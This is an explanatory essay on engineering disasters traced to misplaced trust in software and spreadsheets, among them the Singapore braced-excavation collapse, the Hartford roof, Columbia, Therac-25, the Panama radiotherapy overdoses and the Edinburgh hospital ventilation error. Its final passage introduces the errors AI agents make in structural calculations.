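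When the movements at the section that later collapsed passed the alarm level, the designers did a back analysis, which means adjusting the inputs until the program reproduces the instrument readings. They did this twice and relaxed the alarm level each time. They lowered the strength of the clay until the largest computed movement matched the largest measured one. But Endicott points out that the computed shape of the wall did not match the measured shape, which was bent so sharply that the wall's steel had begun to yield. Weakening the clay also raised the strut forces in the model, while the measured forces were falling. A back analysis that matched all the measurements would have shown that something was wrong with the struts. The Singapore Government's *Committee of Inquiry Concludes String of Critical Design Errors Caused Collapse* (2005) describes how such an analysis can degenerate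 into a "curve fitting exercise" to justify continuing the work.

The alarms on the struts had a similar limitation. Their designers had worried about a strut carrying too much force, so the lowest alarm went off at 50% of the design load. Workers had jacked each strut tight against the wall, but the strut at the ninth level lost most of the jacking force within an hour. Its load never rose above 35% of the design value, so it gave the wall far too little support. On the morning of the collapse, with the walers visibly buckling, the site engineer checked the readings and was reassured to find them below the alarm level.

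By then people had been hearing loud metallic noises from the struts. *Collapse of Braced Excavation in Singapore* (Ishihara, 2011) reports that the inner edge of one waler had slipped down 5 or 6 cm that morning and about 20 cm by 2.45 pm. Workers poured concrete into the walers to strengthen them until they were ordered to leave.

### Causes and prosecutions

The inquiry traced the collapse to both design errors, the weak walls and the weak connections, and listed many other failings in construction and management. It is still debatable which of them mattered most. The connections failed first, and Endicott notes that the wall had yielded at only one level, but would have had to yield at two to fail on its own. Asked a similar question at the 2006 meeting, Davies replied that a design with the correct clay strength would have had thicker, deeper walls and much stronger struts at the eighth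 level, and could have survived the loss of the struts at the ninth.

David Hight, who appeared for Nishimatsu, argued that the design errors did not make the collapse inevitable. He reasoned that something else must have triggered it because the forces in the struts had stopped rising, and suggested that the walls and the posts supporting the struts had shifted vertically relative to each other. Ishihara emphasises a buried valley that the original boreholes, at least 20 m apart, had missed. The foot of the wall did not reach as far into firm ground there as the designers intended.

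Davies and Hight both worked for parties with something to lose, but their accounts are compatible. Hight explained why the collapse happened that afternoon, and Davies explained why the structure could not withstand it. Method A therefore probably did not start the collapse, but it left the structure without much of the strength that might have contained it.

Tunnels & Tunnelling reported that prosecutors charged Nishimatsu, three of its executives and an LTA official. According to a later report in the magazine, the company pleaded guilty to failing to ensure that the site was of sound construction, admitted that it was largely responsible for the design errors, and paid a fine of US$74,368. The courts also fined the four individuals. The design manager and the project co-ordinator each had to pay S$200,000 for blindly approving the flawed designs. Singapore began to require independent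 checks of temporary works such as this trench.

### The Hartford Civic Center roof

A generation earlier, computer analysis had already given engineers misplaced confidence in the roof of the Civic Center arena in Hartford, Connecticut. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars, measuring 91 by 110 m. It had two horizontal layers 6.4 m apart, with diagonal bars between them, and rested on only four supports. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) explains that the designers departed from standard practice in several ways to save money, and relied on a then state-of-the-art computer analysis to show that the result was safe.

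The bars in the top layer were in compression. A slender bar in compression can buckle, or bow sideways, under far less force than it takes to crush the steel. The force it can carry depends heavily on the distance between its braced points. In the simplest case, doubling that distance cuts the buckling force to a quarter. The top bars were 9.14 m long, and the designers assumed that other members braced them at the middle, leaving two lengths of 4.57 m. In the finished roof, the bars around the edge had no effective brace at the middle. The inner bars were braced there in only one direction, through a flexible connection that made the brace act more like a spring than a firm support.

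The computer model could not reveal this because it left out the braces. Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated the collapse for the city, found that the model contained only the bars of the top and bottom layers and the main diagonals, with the weight of the roof applied only where these met. The program calculated the forces in that simpler frame, and the designers judged the strength of the real bars by assuming that the braces worked. The investigators wrote that the designers would have detected the instability if the model had included the missing members and loads. ASCE (2020) also attributes the failure to find the weak areas to the simplified model.

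The builders assembled the frame on the ground in the early 1970s and then lifted it into place. Inspectors had already reported excessive sagging at some joints. Once the frame was up, but before it carried the roof deck, its measured sag was twice what the computer had predicted. The engineers replied that such differences between theory and reality were to be expected.

A rough calculation shows why that answer was not good enough. The frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot, not the 18 the designers had estimated. In this type of analysis, sag is proportional to load, so the extra weight should have increased the sag by about 28%, but the measured increase was 100%. Even allowing for the extra weight, the frame was much more flexible than the model, which pointed to a missing or ineffective part.

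Because of the sag, a subcontractor could not fit the panels along the roof's edge and had to cut and rebuild their supports. After the arena opened, members of the public complained about it, and Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse* records that the designers again defended their work. The city had waived the outside review it normally required for projects of this size.

At 4.19 a.m. on 18 January 1978, after a heavy snowfall, the roof fell into the empty arena, where about 5,000 people had watched basketball the evening before. The total load was 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, about half of the 140 the roof should have been able to carry. The investigators calculated that the worst bars at the edge were overloaded by 852%. A real bar bows before it carries that much, and the force passes to its neighbours. This is how the roof stood for five years, although the investigators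 believed it had been failing since its completion.

A second firm, Loomis and Loomis, agreed that gross design errors were responsible but thought the bars had first twisted rather than bowed. A consultant for the architect's insurer blamed a faulty weld at the scoreboard, but none of the other investigators accepted this. The original engineers disputed the Zetlin report. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on which explanation was right.

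### Columbia and the Crater formula

During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up sixteen days later on its way back to Earth. While it was still in orbit, engineers at NASA and its contractors estimated the damage partly with Crater, a formula for how deep a piece of debris will dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, given its size, density and speed. Engineers had earlier fitted Crater to the results of impact tests and used it mainly for small debris such as bits of ice.

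The largest piece of foam in those tests had a volume of 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated that the piece that hit Columbia could be as large as 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the volume. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought a ratio of about 400 was more likely. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to such large debris, but did not consult more experienced colleagues at another Boeing office.

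Unlike the programs in Singapore and Hartford, Crater gave an alarming answer. It predicted that the foam would dig deeper than the thickness of the tile, which would expose the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the depth of damage in tests and did not allow for the denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The second reason had some merit. The first was weaker, because the test pieces were only about a ninth as long and wide as the foam, and overestimates for small pieces are weak evidence that the formula also overestimates damage from large ones.

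An automatic warning would have been easy to add to Crater, since it only required comparing the volume of the debris with that of the largest piece in the tests. The same kind of warning is possible for a surrogate model that receives inputs beyond its training data. A warning would have been harder to add to PLAXIS, because it is impossible to tell from a friction angle alone whether a clay is soft enough for Method A to overstate its strength. At Hartford, no check on the input values could have found braces that the engineers had never entered.

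But the Columbia engineers knew without a warning that the foam was far outside the range of the test data. They said so near the bottom of a slide, where they gave both volumes, but the slide's heading presented the test data as a reason to think the prediction was conservative. A manager who summarised the work for the team in charge of the mission told them that the foam did not threaten the safety of the flight. The board found that senior managers did not hear about the uncertainties behind this conclusion and did not ask how the engineers had reached it. Managers had also ended the engineers' attempts to get pictures of the wing in orbit, the one measurement that could have tested the prediction.

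The foam had struck the front edge of the wing, not the tiles. This edge was made of reinforced carbon panels, for which the engineers had a separate formula based on tests with ice. They adjusted it by judgment because foam is lighter, and concluded that the foam would probably not break through. All seven astronauts died on 1 February 2003. That July, investigators fired a piece of foam of about the same size at a real panel, and it made a hole roughly 40 cm across.

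## Therac-25 and Panama: radiotherapy software trusted without an independent check

Radiotherapy staff can check a dose before they treat anyone by measuring the beam's dose in a tank of water or calculating it by hand. A cancer hospital in Panama did neither when its physicists changed how they used a planning program in 2000, and 28 patients received far too much radiation. Hospitals that used the Therac-25, a treatment machine of the 1980s, did test it, but they found nothing wrong because its faults appeared only when an operator pressed keys at particular moments.

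### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with a beam of electrons. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals in the United States and Canada. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation. The standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

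The machine could aim its electrons directly at the patient to treat shallow tumours, or at a target that turned them into X-rays to treat deeper ones. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. The equipment for electron treatment included magnets that spread the beam over a safe area. For X-rays, it was the target and a cone that evened out the beam. The cone absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much current as electron treatment. In a third position, a mirror and a lamp showed where the beam would strike, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was a beam at X-ray strength with the turntable in one of the other two positions.

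### An edit within eight seconds

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, was entering a prescription for electron treatment. Most of her patients needed X-rays, and she typed "x" out of habit. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

Several parts of the program ran at the same time and shared data. When the cursor first reached the bottom line, one part recorded that the prescription was complete. A second part looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout that time, but because of a programming error it stopped checking after the first of several short delays. The operator made her correction after the checking had stopped and before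 the eight seconds were up, so the beam kept its X-ray settings. A third part used the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, nothing in the program compared the beam settings with the turntable position.

The prescribed dose was 1.8 gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed radiation dose. Later simulations suggest the patient received 165 to 250 Gy in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. A whole-body dose of 5 Gy kills about half of the people who receive it.

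The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 the operator had requested. The reading was low because the intense beam had overwhelmed the detectors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, at one clinic about 40 times on some days, and pressing a single key resumed treatment. The operator pressed it, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up from the table. He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month.

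After the first of these accidents, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until he could produce it at will, which took practice because he had to type quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

### A counter that returned to zero

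A different fault caused the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The operator had used the mirror to check the patient's position and then gave the command to move the turntable back for treatment. While the machine was getting ready, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times. Each pass added one to a counter, and if the counter was not zero, another routine checked the turntable's position.

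But the counter occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. On every 256th pass it went from 255 back to 0, and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the command at that moment, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror still in its path. The patient should have received 0.86 Gy in total and may have received 80 to 100 Gy. He already had terminal cancer, but he died that April from complications of the overdose.

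AECL corrected the fault by giving the variable a fixed value on every pass instead of adding one. Ordinary testing could easily have missed it. Even if each command had a one in 256 chance of meeting the zero, a tester who tried it 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing the fault. Leveson and Turner could not establish which errors caused the three earlier overdoses, though an FDA official thought the one in Hamilton, Ontario, was probably the same as this one. (The FDA, the US Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical devices.)

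### The protection AECL left out

AECL had developed two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with a French company, CGR. Each was an existing machine with a computer added for convenience. Both kept their hardware interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from coming on when something is out of place. For the Therac-25, AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware and relied more on software, some of which came from the two earlier machines.

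Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, heard about the Tyler accidents and looked for the same fault in his Therac-20. He had noticed that the machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students started to use it, sometimes three times a week. The students made many typing mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and Borger found that some of these corrections triggered the same software error as in Tyler. Separate circuits on the Therac-20 kept the beam off when this happened, so the fault had been a nuisance since the centre acquired the machine but had hurt nobody.

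Leveson (2017) concludes in *The Therac-25* that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular setting. The Therac-20's good record reflected the combination of the program and the interlocks, so it was poor evidence for using the program without them.

AECL could have restored some of this protection before anyone was hurt in Tyler. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate device to measure the turntable's position, and the Canadian regulator asked for one in November. AECL did not announce one until February 1987, after the sixth overdose.

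### The manufacturer's figures and replies

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis of the machine assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left out any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the probability that it would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure and think both covered only hardware failures. The machine in Tyler had treated a little over 500 patients when it fired with the wrong settings.

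The company was just as confident when hospitals complained. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. AECL replied three days later that it could not. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, AECL's engineers suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the failure. AECL modified the switches and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, but it told the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

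This figure also misled hospital staff. In December 1985, a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn, and the hospital asked AECL whether the machine could have caused it. AECL replied with two pages of reasons why it could not have, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. By then AECL knew about the injury in Hamilton and, according to an FDA memo, had been notified of a lawsuit from the Marietta patient. Yakima's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed the patient was overdosed because AECL had claimed such a large improvement in safety. The first Tyler accident came less than a month after AECL's letter.

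Leveson writes that in every software accident she studied over 30 years, someone had used a calculated probability to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen. Her sample contains only accidents, so it cannot show how often such calculations are right. AECL's figures had a more basic flaw, because they excluded the software, which was the part of the machine that failed.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor key and tape over the switch beneath it. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

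### From machine control to calculation

The Therac-25 is only partly comparable to engineers' programs because its software controlled a machine rather than calculating a design. Its faults depended on timing, whereas a structural analysis program normally gives the same answer for the same input. The beam also did its damage in less than a second, while an engineer usually has days or weeks to check a calculation before anyone builds from it.

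The lesson about the interlocks also applies to design offices. An office may have used a program safely for years because its engineers caught the errors with hand checks. If it then drops the hand checks, its safety record is no longer good evidence that the program's results are safe. Something similar happened in Singapore, where the designers first used PLAXIS to check another program and then replaced that program with it. The maker's replies are also relevant to engineers, since a vendor's failure to reproduce an error is weak evidence that the user imagined it.

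In Panama, the software did perform a calculation, and the staff had time to check it.

### Five blocks in a program for four

The Instituto Oncológico Nacional treated pelvic cancers with a beam of gamma rays from radioactive cobalt. To protect healthy tissue, staff put shielding blocks in the beam. A physicist traced the outline of each block on an electronic tablet, and a planning program from the US company Multidata calculated how long to leave the beam on. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001).

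When the program produced a full map of the dose, it accepted at most four blocks for each beam. One of the doctors wanted maps for treatments with five. At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, knowing that this would make the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found that they could enter all the blocks as if they were one, by tracing the inner edges in one loop and the outer edges in a second. This was also quicker, so they began to do it for patients with only four blocks.

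The calculated time was essentially correct if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice as long as it should have been if they ran in the same direction. Either way, the program displayed no warning, and its printout showed the blocks in the right places. The physicists had not written the method down, and they apparently traced the loops differently for different patients.

The IAEA team reproduced the error with a single small block in one corner, so the number of blocks was not the cause. The team does not explain the arithmetic, but a common formula for the area inside an outline would produce this error, because it makes the area positive or negative depending on the direction of the loop. Suppose the beam covers 225 cm² and the blocks cover 40 cm² of it, leaving 185 cm² open. If the loops around the beam and the open area run in opposite directions, the formula gives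 225 − 185 = 40 cm², the correct blocked area. If they run in the same direction, it gives 225 + 185 = 410 cm², which is more than the whole beam.

If the program worked this way, it could have caught the error by comparing the blocked area with the area of the beam. For a single loop, it would only have to ignore the minus sign, which is consistent with the manual's statement that an outline's direction makes no difference. A physicist who had read that statement would have had little reason to worry about the direction of the loops.

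### The check that would have caught it

The dose from one beam is the machine's dose rate multiplied by the time and a few correction factors, which physicists look up or measure. The IAEA team used this method to work out what each patient had received. For one patient, the beam from the front ran for 1.32 minutes at 1.75 Gy per minute. About 51% of the dose reached the depth of the tumour. A factor of 1.05 allowed for the size of the beam, and 0.982 for the tray that held the blocks:

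1.75 × 1.32 × 0.51 × 1.05 × 0.982 = 1.21 Gy

The beam from the back gave the same dose, and the two from the sides gave 0.70 Gy each. The patient therefore received 3.82 Gy a day, when about 2 Gy is normal, and died of radiation injuries seven weeks after treatment.

A physicist could have done this calculation by hand in a few minutes for each patient. The IAEA's tests showed that blocks in the corners hardly changed the dose in the middle of the beam, so even a check that ignored them would have exposed a doubling. Comparing treatment times between patients would also have helped. Ten others with similar cancers had times of 0.25 to 0.9 minutes per beam, roughly half those of the overexposed patients.

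Two physicists checked every chart, but only to confirm that the numbers matched the prescription and the printout. They assumed the calculated time was correct, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output. In November 2000, doctors noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea and asked for a review. The physicists went through the charts and found nothing wrong.

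Auditors visited in February 2001, while the overdoses were still going on. They measured doses in a water tank and found them within 2.1% of the program's figures. But nobody had told them about the new way of entering blocks, so they did not test it. The physicists found the problem in March, and a test in a water tank confirmed it.

The FDA put the overdoses at 20 to 100% above the prescribed dose. By the end of May 2001, eight of the 28 patients had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation. DOTmed quotes a later count of 21 deaths by August 2003, 17 of them attributed to radiation. According to *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, the hospital treated 478 patients for pelvic cancers during those months. Most of them were not overdosed, which may have made the pattern harder to see.

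### Who answered for the overdoses

The IAEA's report finds causes at both the hospital and Multidata, though it does not address legal responsibility. The physicists had not tested their new method or asked Multidata about it. The hospital had no written procedures for the planning program, and it treated 70 to 80 patients a day on one machine. The regulator had been asking the hospital for quality assurance documents since 1997, but never received all of them. The program accepted outlines that it could not handle, and its manual did not explain how to trace a block. The manual did tell users to verify the results independently, advice the FDA repeated after the accident.

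The hospital's staff received the heaviest penalties. AuntMinnie's *Panama health ministry sanctions 12 employees* (2001) describes protests by people who said the ministry had condemned doctors without hearing them. Prosecutors charged three of the physicists, and in 2004 a court convicted two and sentenced them to prison. Multidata agreed to a US court order in 2003 that stopped it from making and distributing its planning software until it met the FDA's quality requirements.

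After the Therac-25 accidents, regulators directed their demands at the manufacturer, AECL. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, and in February 1987 it told AECL to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL then had to add hardware protection as well as correct the software. The lawsuits whose outcomes Leveson and Turner report were settled, so no judge ruled on who was to blame.

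Some of this difference is justified. The Therac-25's users could not inspect its program, its display showed a low dose during an overdose, and AECL assured them that an overdose was impossible. The physicists in Panama had changed the procedure themselves and had all the numbers they needed for a hand check. But that does not excuse Multidata for omitting a warning, regardless of a vendor's legal liability. Multidata could have prevented the error at every hospital with one change to the program, while the physicists had to catch it separately for each patient. The IAEA recommended that planning programs display a warning when users depart from the instructions.

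## Wrong data in spreadsheets and software libraries

In Panama, the program mishandled accurate outlines that the physicists had entered. A calculation can also go wrong if one of its inputs is wrong, even when everything else works properly. A wrong number in a 2012 spreadsheet for a new hospital in Edinburgh went uncorrected through the tender, the contract and the completion tests. The Scottish government halted the opening in July 2019, five days before the hospital was due to open, because some critical care rooms were getting less than half the recommended supply of air.

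### Ten air changes an hour

The £150 million building houses the Royal Hospital for Children and Young People and a department of clinical neuroscience. NHS Lothian, the local health board, commissioned it. The fullest account of what went wrong is the *Interim Report* (2025) of the Scottish Hospitals Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by Lord Brodie.

Engineers describe ventilation by the number of air changes per hour, which is the volume of air supplied in an hour divided by the volume of the room. Scottish guidance, in a document called SHTM 03-01, recommends 10 for critical care and 6 for ordinary wards. Suppose a patient gives off germs at a steady rate S in a room of volume V, the air mixes well, and only the ventilation removes the germs. With n air changes an hour, their concentration settles at

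S / (nV)

so 4 changes instead of 10 make it two and a half times as high. The air also clears more slowly once the source has gone. Removing 99% of the germs takes ln(100)/n hours, or about 28 minutes at 10 changes and 69 minutes at 4.

Real infections are less predictable than this. The Scottish Hospitals Inquiry found that the scientific basis for the exact figures is limited and rests largely on work from the early 1970s. The old children's hospital had no mechanical ventilation, and staff kept patients safe with other precautions. But the inquiry accepted expert evidence that providing 4 air changes an hour where guidance recommends 10 is an unacceptable risk unless the hospital takes such precautions.

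### How 10 became 4

Hospital designers usually record what each room needs on a room data sheet of four or five pages. A large hospital has hundreds of rooms, so the full set can run to thousands of pages. In December 2009 the design team asked its building services engineers, Hulley and Kirkwood, to summarise the figures in a single spreadsheet, known as the environmental matrix. NHS Lothian sent them sheets from a standard NHS database, but the engineers considered the data incomplete and inconsistent with the latest guidance, and they typed in the values by hand.

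The first version, from September 2010, already gave single rooms in critical care 4 air changes, although a guidance note at the front said 10. The engineers corrected this in December. (The inquiry's lawyers later described the initial versions as correct, but the interim report records this early mistake.)

The error came back in February 2012, when the engineers added a "room function reference sheet", a short list of the settings for each type of room. It gave 4 air changes for a bedroom, 4 for a multi-bed ward and 10 for an "HDU" (high dependency unit), their term for critical care. The engineers then assigned every room in the matrix a type, which determined its settings. They labelled the critical care bed spaces outside the isolation rooms as bedrooms or multi-bed wards, so these rooms got 4 air changes. They did not assign any room the HDU type, which had the right value.

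Michael O'Donnell, one of the engineers, told the inquiry that this was a mistake, and that the new sheet had perhaps "blinded" him and others to the error. They had added the sheet to make the matrix easier to review. Two weeks later the firm wrote a report on room temperatures that left out critical care because those rooms would receive about 10 air changes. The inquiry took this as evidence that nobody had chosen the lower figure on purpose.

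An automatic check for unusual values would have missed the error, because the engineers had deliberately given ordinary bedrooms 4 air changes instead of 6, as patients there could also open a window. The number was wrong only because of the department the room was in. Listing the room types that no room used would have revealed a problem, and so would comparing the critical care rows with the note at the front.

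### A confirmation that tested nothing

On 28 February 2012 NHS Lothian's technical advisers, Mott MacDonald, emailed the design team to ask them to confirm that the design followed NHS guidance. The team did so on 16 March, but O'Donnell later accepted that the statement was incorrect. The engineers issued the final version of the matrix in September, and nobody asked them to repeat the confirmation.

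The Scottish Hospitals Inquiry's *Closing Submission by Counsel to the Inquiry*, which is argument and not a finding, suggests that a fresh request for confirmation might have led the engineers to spot the error. The interim report is more doubtful, because the engineers sincerely believed that the matrix matched the guidance. That doubt seems right, since the error was already there when they gave their first confirmation. A second would have helped only if it had made someone compare the rows with the guidance. Mott MacDonald could have asked for that comparison instead, for example as a list of the critical care rooms with the recommended figure beside each one.

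NHS Lothian was also reassured by the contract, which would require the builder to follow NHS guidance and place the design risk on a private company, but neither provision corrected the number.

### Two bids with different numbers

In November 2010 the Scottish government had changed how it would pay for the hospital. A private company would now finance, build and maintain it in return for annual payments, so NHS Lothian had to hold a new competition. NHS Lothian gave bidders the matrix but excluded the engineers who had written it from the process, so bidders could not ask them whether the 4 was deliberate. O'Donnell thought the matrix was only for information. According to counsel to the Scottish Hospitals Inquiry, NHS Lothian did not intend bidders to rely on it either. But the tender documents required bidders to confirm that they accepted the matrix and to list any changes.

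Three consortia submitted final bids in January 2014. One, Mosaic, changed some critical care rooms to 10 air changes and marked the change in red. Another, IHS Lothian, accepted the matrix as it stood and enclosed room data sheets that repeated the wrong values. Both promised to follow SHTM 03-01, and the evaluators judged both bids compliant. They noted that IHS Lothian's engineering proposals lacked detail on compliance, but still scored them as satisfactory. IHS Lothian won on its overall score.

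Mott MacDonald's staff told the Scottish Hospitals Inquiry that each team had two or three hours to review a bidder's answer to each question, and that checking the bids fully would have taken months. They also said that different figures were not a warning sign at a stage when bidders had only outline designs. The inquiry was not persuaded that a more intense review would have been proportionate.

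That is reasonable for a matrix covering hundreds of rooms. But the bidders had submitted only a limited number of room data sheets, for key and typical rooms, and the inquiry's lawyers called the failure to review them a missed opportunity. Comparing the bids with each other would have taken even less work. Mosaic had altered other values to suit its own engineering approach, so a difference between bids did not prove a mistake. Even so, two bidders had promised to follow the same guidance, yet for the same kind of room one gave 4 air changes and the other gave 10. An evaluator who noticed could have asked why.

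### From the contract to the building

After the award, architects copied the figures from the matrix into more room data sheets. They reported the inconsistencies they saw, but the figures for the critical care rooms were consistently wrong. The new ventilation designers, TÜV SÜD Wallace Whittle, then tidied the list of room types. They deleted the HDU type because no room used it, which also removed the correct figure of 10. NHS Lothian signed the contract in February 2015.

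Later that year the same firm went through the matrix line by line and noticed that the guidance note called for 10 air changes in critical care while the room entries gave 4. Its lead designer, Stewart McKechnie, believed that SHTM 03-01 required 10 only in isolation rooms. The firm added the words "for isolation cubicles" to the note and left the room entries at 4. The parties had agreed that changes would be marked in red, and the firm marked others but not this one. The inquiry rejected McKechnie's reading of the guidance and found that the unmarked change disguised the error, whether or not he intended it to. This was the most thorough check anyone had made of the matrix, and it found the contradiction but resolved it by changing the correct entry. The firm could not tell from the contradiction alone which entry was wrong, and only the client could settle what it wanted.

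NHS Lothian had further chances to notice the error. In February 2017 a member of its project team read the table in SHTM 03-01 and found that the cancer ward, too, had a lower air change rate than the guidance recommended, but nobody then checked critical care. The health board also had a long dispute with IHS Lothian over the air pressure in rooms with several beds, some of them in critical care. The board's clinical director, Janice Mackenzie, knew where the critical care rooms were but not that the guidance set different values for them. Ronnie Henderson, its commissioning manager, knew the guidance but did not realise that any of the rooms were in critical care. The spreadsheet identified the department as B1, a code he did not know. In February 2019 the board signed a settlement that accepted 4 air changes in 14 of the rooms, including those in critical care.

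The completion tests could not reveal the error either. The contractor's specialists measured the airflow at each grille and compared it with the design flow, which the designers had worked out from the matrix. An independent tester certified the building as complete against criteria that also referred to the matrix. These tests verified that the system delivered the specified airflow, but nobody had validated the specification.

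Donald Inverarity, an infection control doctor, was concerned that the hospital had no suitable report comparing its ventilation with the guidance itself. NHS Lothian hired the Institute of Occupational Medicine to make that comparison, and the institute found the shortfall in June 2019. The Scottish Hospitals Inquiry's *Note on issues with the ventilation system outside of Critical Care areas* records that the institute and later reviewers logged 81 ventilation issues. Some turned out not to be problems, and others were minor.

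By then the only remedy was to replace most of the critical care ventilation system, because engineers size ducts and air handling units for a particular flow. The hospital did not open fully until March 2021. The interim report gives £16.8 million as the reported cost of the delay, while BBC News' *Sick Kids opening delayed by unclear NHS design* describes a £16 million upgrade. NHS Lothian rescheduled about 2,255 appointments and had started paying for a building it could not use. The inquiry found no sign that the old building had harmed children treated there during the delay.

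The Jersey Evening Post reported that the auditors Grant Thornton called the affair a "collective failure". The inquiry concluded that the problems would probably not have arisen without the spreadsheet error, but that a clear brief before the contract would also have prevented them. It recommended that health boards specify the figures for every room themselves and never rely on a contractor's general promise to follow guidance.

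### How often spreadsheets contain errors

Researchers have measured spreadsheet errors by asking people to build a spreadsheet for a written problem with a known answer. In 14 such studies, with 967 people working alone, an average of 3.9% of cells were wrong. In one group of experiments, 51% of the spreadsheets contained at least one error, although most had only 25 to 50 cells. Professional programmers have similar error rates. A study of 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T found 3.7 errors per hundred lines.

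These percentages look small, but they add up quickly. If each formula has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error among n formulas is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 40 cells and an error rate of 2%, this gives a 55% chance of at least one error, close to the 51% in the experiments. For 500 formulas and a rate of 1%, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, with an average of five errors. At a rate of 3.9%, an error is practically certain, and the average is about 20. Even an engineer who gets only one formula in a thousand wrong has a 39% chance of making a mistake somewhere in the 500.

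The calculation assumes that people write every formula separately, but they often write one and copy it down a column. If the 500 cells contain only 50 different formulas, the chance of at least one error falls to 39% at an error rate of 1% per formula, but each error spreads to every copy, much as one wrong room type in Edinburgh set the value for many rooms. The error rates also include errors regardless of their consequences, so they do not measure how often a spreadsheet leads to an unsafe design.

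Reading through the formulas finds many of these errors, but far from all. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet in which he had planted eight errors. He took steps to stop them from rushing, and working alone they found 63% of the errors. The overall rate across eight laboratory experiments with 982 participants was also 63%. If every error is equally easy to find, a person with that success rate has about a 2.5% chance of catching all eight.

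At this success rate, one inspection of the 500 formulas with a 1% error rate would reduce the average number of errors from five to just under two, leaving an 84% chance that at least one remained. A second inspector with the same success rate would reduce that chance to 50%, and a third to 22%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each inspector misses errors at random, whereas some errors are hard for everyone to find.

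The Edinburgh error was probably harder to find than those in the experiments. A student who inspects a formula can compare it with the problem it should solve. The row for a critical care room listed a plausible room type and the correct setting for that type, so a reviewer had to know what critical care patients need to notice that the type was wrong.

### Wrong values in a program's library

Structural engineers meet a similar problem when they choose a steel beam by name and the program takes the wrong dimensions or stiffness from its built-in library. The wrong steel section reported to CROSS in 2026 was such an error. The user has typed nothing wrong, so rereading the input will not reveal the error. A checker who uses the same program will get the same false value, which makes it a common-cause error.

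Still, an engineer can test a library entry in a few lines. How much a beam resists bending depends on its second moment of area, I, which measures how far its steel lies from mid-depth. Take an I-shaped beam 450 mm deep, with flanges (the top and bottom plates) 190 mm wide and 13 mm thick, and a web, the upright plate between them, 9 mm thick. The centre of each flange is 218.5 mm from mid-depth, and the web is 424 mm high, so

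I ≈ 2 × (190 × 13) × 218.5² + 9 × 424³/12 ≈ 293 million mm⁴

The small curved corners of a real rolled beam add a little to this. If someone had swapped two digits and the library listed 923 million, the program would calculate about a third of the true sag for a simple beam under a given load. The hand calculation would reveal the mistake at once. It would miss an error of 1 or 2%, but an error that small would rarely matter.

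CROSS issued another warning in 2025, about firms that keep using outdated software. These firms may also keep library errors that the maker has since corrected. But a faulty library or program repeats the same mistake across projects, so someone who sees many projects may recognise it, as the building control officer did in 2016.

Even with a correct library, a user can pick the wrong entry. The designer of the cracked first-floor slab modelled masonry as concrete. The program's properties for concrete may have been accurate, as the 10 air changes in Edinburgh's list of room types were, but they were for the wrong material. Checking the library would not have found this mistake. The designer needed to print the material assigned to each wall and check it against the drawings.

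## How AI systems produce engineering calculations, and the errors they make

The designer of the cracked slab chose the wrong material by hand. An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and act on the results, can now make such choices itself. It may make hundreds in a row as it turns a written description of a building into input for an analysis program. In 2026 tests on simple frames, the best systems had an average accuracy of 90 to 100%. Their remaining errors, such as a load missing from one beam, would be familiar to any checking engineer, and some leave the output looking normal.

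### From a description to a set of forces

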